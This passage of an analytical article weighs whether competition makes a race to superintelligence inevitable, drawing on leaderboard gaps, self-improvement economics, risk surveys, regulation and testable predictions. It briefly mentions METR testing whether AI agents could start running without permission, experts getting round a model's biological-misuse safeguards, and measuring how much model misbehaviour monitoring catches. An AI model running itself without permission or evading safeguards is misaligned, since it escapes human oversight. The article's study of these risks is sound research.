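Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Only two weeks earlier, Meta and Nvidia had objected to slowing down, so the accord presumably contains little that would slow them. Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

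The EU's rules come closest to binding everyone, because they also apply to Chinese companies that sell in Europe. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and demand that it withdraw a dangerous model. But the rules mostly concern models that companies put on the market. A developer could train a more powerful model elsewhere, use it to speed up its own research and never sell it in Europe.

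American state laws are weaker. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of the valuation at which Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy the California law and kept a different one for its real decisions. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. The public and other governments can still learn from laws like these what companies are doing, which helps anyone who later wants to negotiate a limit.

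Congress could bind every American developer with a single law. In November Amodei proposed one that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts think his proposal wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of some kind of law, but Trump can veto it.

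No American law can bind Chinese developers who stay out of the American market. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to meet by November. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that work on the dialogue had begun. He said the countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, and that he expected them to share methods for testing models before release.

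Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later in November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in writing. Around the same time, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

This is a start, but it doesn't restrict the race itself. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until nine years later. A warning channel helps both sides whether or not they are racing, so agreeing to one is weak evidence that they would also agree to slow down.

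### How much a few weeks count

Companies have shown that they can stop training for a short time without collapsing, which disproves the claim that competition makes even short pauses impossible. The strong form of the thesis could still be true, because it is about how the race ends and allows for a few short pauses along the way.

The pauses count only slightly against the weak form. Suppose someone thinks the weak form is 50% likely to be true, and that short pauses after accidents were 95% likely if it is false and 80% likely if it is true. After seeing the pauses, they should lower their estimate to about 46%. Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence, because no accident forced it and the company could have fallen behind its competitors, but the other explanations already mentioned may account for it.

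The evidence against the thesis would be much stronger if a company had slowed down because a rival did, or had kept to a delay while a rival overtook it. Neither has clearly happened. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly announced their pauses late, which gave rivals few chances to follow, so the lack of imitation isn't strong evidence for the thesis either. A company that wanted others to join a pause would do better to announce it in advance and let outside evaluators confirm it.

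Anthropic has to decide in January 2027 whether to start training or wait longer. By then its rivals will have known about the delay for at least a month, and METR's researchers should be able to tell whether the delay is real.

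## Measuring the quantities that decide between the two views

The harm a six-week delay does to a developer depends on how close its rivals are and what they could do with a lead. The models reach different conclusions mainly because they are built on different assumptions about factors like these. Researchers have measured some of these factors fairly well and others hardly at all.

### How long a lead lasts

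Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, first place changed hands 17 times, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks.

This is the best evidence against a large first-mover prize, but it counts models rather than companies, and OpenAI often overtook itself. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the top model for all but about three weeks between June 2025 and June 2026. A fairer test is how long another company took to match each of OpenAI's records:

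| OpenAI model | Release | First match by another company | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), within 0.3 points | 47 |

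The gaps do not appear to be growing. The last one is effectively a tie, since both scores have a margin of error of several points. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place by one point, but Epoch's later scores put GPT-5.5 Pro back in first. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a different index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

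Open models, which anyone can download, are further behind. The best one on Epoch's list in June 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months older. Even that score may understate the gap. A comparison across 17 benchmarks found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose questions are secret.

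A company that reaches a new level first therefore has it to itself for two or three months. This short lead favours the critics of the inevitability thesis, at least for commercial competition. Two months might still be decisive if a model could cripple a rival's computers in that time. The thesis would gain support if rivals began to need more than six months to catch up.

### Could leads start to compound?

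People still did most of the research behind those scores. If AI systems take it over, a small lead could grow, because the company with the better model would also build its successor faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this feedback must be before AI progress keeps speeding up without any additional people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

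- **The return to research** is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capabilities** is about 6.5 points on Epoch's index for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- **The effect of capabilities on research** is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort.

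The last number must therefore be at least 15%. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points less in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point.

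So the feedback is probably too weak at present, but different assumptions could reverse this conclusion. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added 19%. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their own estimate of 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Outsiders can't determine whether the feedback is strong enough, because companies don't publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents.

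Shortages of chips and electricity could also slow progress, and so could politics. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The acceleration might also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics.

If progress accelerated, a lead could stay the same length in time but become a much larger advantage. The top score on Epoch's index rose by about 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, a two-month lead amounts to less than 3 points, but at three times that rate it would amount to about 8. Tracking the gap in points as well as in weeks would therefore make a runaway lead easier to detect.

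### How many developers are in the race?

In Epoch's June scores, only OpenAI and Anthropic were within a point of the top score. Google and Meta were within 7 points, bringing the total to at least four companies, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot were within 10, bringing it to at least seven. Ten points is seven or eight months of progress at the recent rate.

The cutoff matters because restraint requires every capable rival to cooperate. A developer that needs to be 64% confident that all its rivals will cooperate, as in the RAND example, and is 90% confident in each one, should hold back in a race of four companies but not in a race of seven. The right count depends on how capable a model has to be before it endangers everyone. A short list of developers favours the critics, but the list will grow if slower companies can reach the dangerous level a few months later.

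### What companies haven't released

All these scores are for publicly announced models. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien et al.) reports that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

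If several companies agreed to develop AI at half speed and one secretly continued at full speed, after six weeks it would be three weeks ahead of the agreed pace, which is less than any gap in the table above. After six months it would be three months ahead, about the length of the longest gap. A detection lag of a few weeks therefore favours the critics, while a lag of six months or more favours the thesis.

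METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best outside look at hidden models so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR studied whether AI agents could start running without permission, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. Each company could also withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information, so a company with a large secret lead could have left without the public knowing. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

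The lag may soon grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and 20% expected a public release. One thought companies would sell cheaper models trained to imitate a stronger, unreleased one, in which case rivals might never see the best model.

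Caution can also leave competitors with less to observe. Anthropic's hold on general releases makes misuse harder, but it has this effect too. The law may not make up for this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that companies can avoid some obligations because the rules don't clearly separate research from deployment. Embedded evaluators would help only if they were free to report what they saw.

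### How dangerous competitors think AI is

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Different groups of them answered slightly different questions:

| Probability of human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| From future advances in AI | 5% | 16% |
| From future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
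| From people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

Losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could cause extinction, so the last median should not be higher than the first. It is twice as high, which suggests that many of these answers are rough guesses. The survey also predates the accidents of 2026.

Company leaders have been vaguer. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," which needn't mean extinction. Musk has mostly said 10% to 20%. Altman has said only that the probability is not zero, and Hassabis has said only that it is probably not negligible.

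Whether these numbers are high enough for restraint depends on how people weigh doom against victory. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 5% risk makes a mutual pause stable if doom is more than 19 times as bad as victory is good. At a 25% risk, doom only has to be more than three times as bad. Many people would accept either ratio if doom means that everyone dies.

A company that cares only about profit, as in Fudenberg and Koh's main model, slows down only if the danger is far greater. AI companies' revenues have been roughly tripling each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose profits would grow that fast in a race, and about 1.7-fold a year if every company went at half speed. Pacing then becomes an equilibrium only if the risk of disaster from racing reaches about 42% a year. Amodei's estimate of 25%, spread evenly over ten years, is less than 3% a year.

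This is probably the strongest measured support for the weak form of the thesis. Unless growth slows sharply, commercial incentives alone would keep these companies racing at any level of danger their leaders have admitted to. The critics' case therefore depends on executives and officials also caring about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. That case would be stronger if those people began to estimate the yearly risk at tens of per cent, or accepted large losses because of smaller risks.

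### What each side expects of the other

Whenever racing and restraint are both equilibria, what each side expects the other to do decides the result. These expectations are hard to measure because governments have reasons to misstate them, and the best evidence about China is indirect.

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly aims to spread existing AI through industry and public services. The next month, according to the Financial Times, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. A government racing to build superintelligence would probably have let them buy every chip they could get, though the regulators may have been protecting Chinese chipmakers. An official safety framework from 2024 warned that AI might one day try to seize control from people, and 17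 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that December.

So the Chinese government seems less committed to a race for superintelligence than many American hawks assume, but it might not match an American slowdown with one of its own. In May 2026 Alibaba's best model scored about the same as an American one from six months earlier, and China might use a pause to catch up. Chinese officials also have little reason to expect American restraint, given Trump's statements and the restrictions on chip sales.

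Researchers could measure expectations more directly by asking officials and executives, anonymously, how likely their main rival would be to slow down if their own side did so first and could prove it. Medians above 64% on both sides would be enough in the RAND example. Low medians would favour the inevitability thesis, although they might also show that neither side knows much about the other.

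### How fast safety advances

Fudenberg and Koh's model compares the speed of safety work with the speed of capabilities work, and there may be no agreed way to do that. Safety has no obvious unit, and progress on one problem can hide a lack of progress on another. In December 2025, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that experts needed about 40 times as long to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse as they had needed for a model released six months earlier. That is impressive progress against misuse, but it doesn't show that a company could control a system much more capable than its staff.

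A more relevant measure would be the share of serious misbehaviour that a company's monitoring catches, on tests its developers haven't seen. If the share rose as AI models became more capable, safety would be keeping up. If it fell, developers would have to move much more slowly than in the theoretical models' examples, and would give up more by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh find, though, that when danger rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the developers do.

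### Predictions that can fail

Someone who predicts that competition will eventually end in disaster can repeat the prediction every year without being proved wrong. The weak form is even harder to disprove, because it allows for something unusual to prevent the disaster. If the United States and China signed a treaty, a defender could call the treaty unusual. Critics can also protect their view from evidence, by blaming each failure to cooperate on bad leaders and insisting that better ones would have succeeded.

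A fair test needs earlier, dated events about which the two views make different predictions. The predictions below are original to this reference, and none of the writers discussed here has endorsed them. A "leading developer" is one of the five companies whose released models score highest on Epoch's index on January 1, 2027.

If the weak form of the thesis is right:

1. By the end of 2027, no leading developer will have delayed a training run by four weeks or more because a rival did.
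2. By the end of 2027, at least one leading developer will have cut short a safety delay or dropped a safety commitment, and named competition as a reason.
3. In 2028, other companies will take a median of more than six months to match each new top score on Epoch's index.
4. At the end of 2030, the United States and China will still have no agreement that limits the development of advanced AI and lets inspectors check it.

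If its critics are right:

1. By the end of 2027, at least two leading developers will have kept to the same written limit on speed for three months, and outside evaluators will have confirmed it.
2. By the end of 2028, a rival will have overtaken a leading developer during an announced delay, and the developer will have completed the delay anyway.
3. In 2028, other companies will take a median of less than four months to match each new top score.
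4. By the end of 2028, the United States and China will have exchanged information about their AI chips or data centres in a form that each can check.

These predictions don't all count equally. Earlier arms treaties took so long to reach that few people would be surprised if there were none with China by 2030, so the lack of one would be weak evidence for the thesis. The predictions about catching up test only the version of the thesis that relies on a large first-mover prize, because rivals that stay close to one another could still race to disaster.

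A delay that a rival matches would be much more informative. Suppose someone gives the two views even odds, and thinks a matched delay by the end of 2027 is 10% likely if the thesis is right and 50% likely if it is wrong. Seeing one should lower their confidence in the thesis to 17%, while seeing none should raise it only to 64%. Even that increase assumes that some leading developer announces a delay early enough for others to match it.
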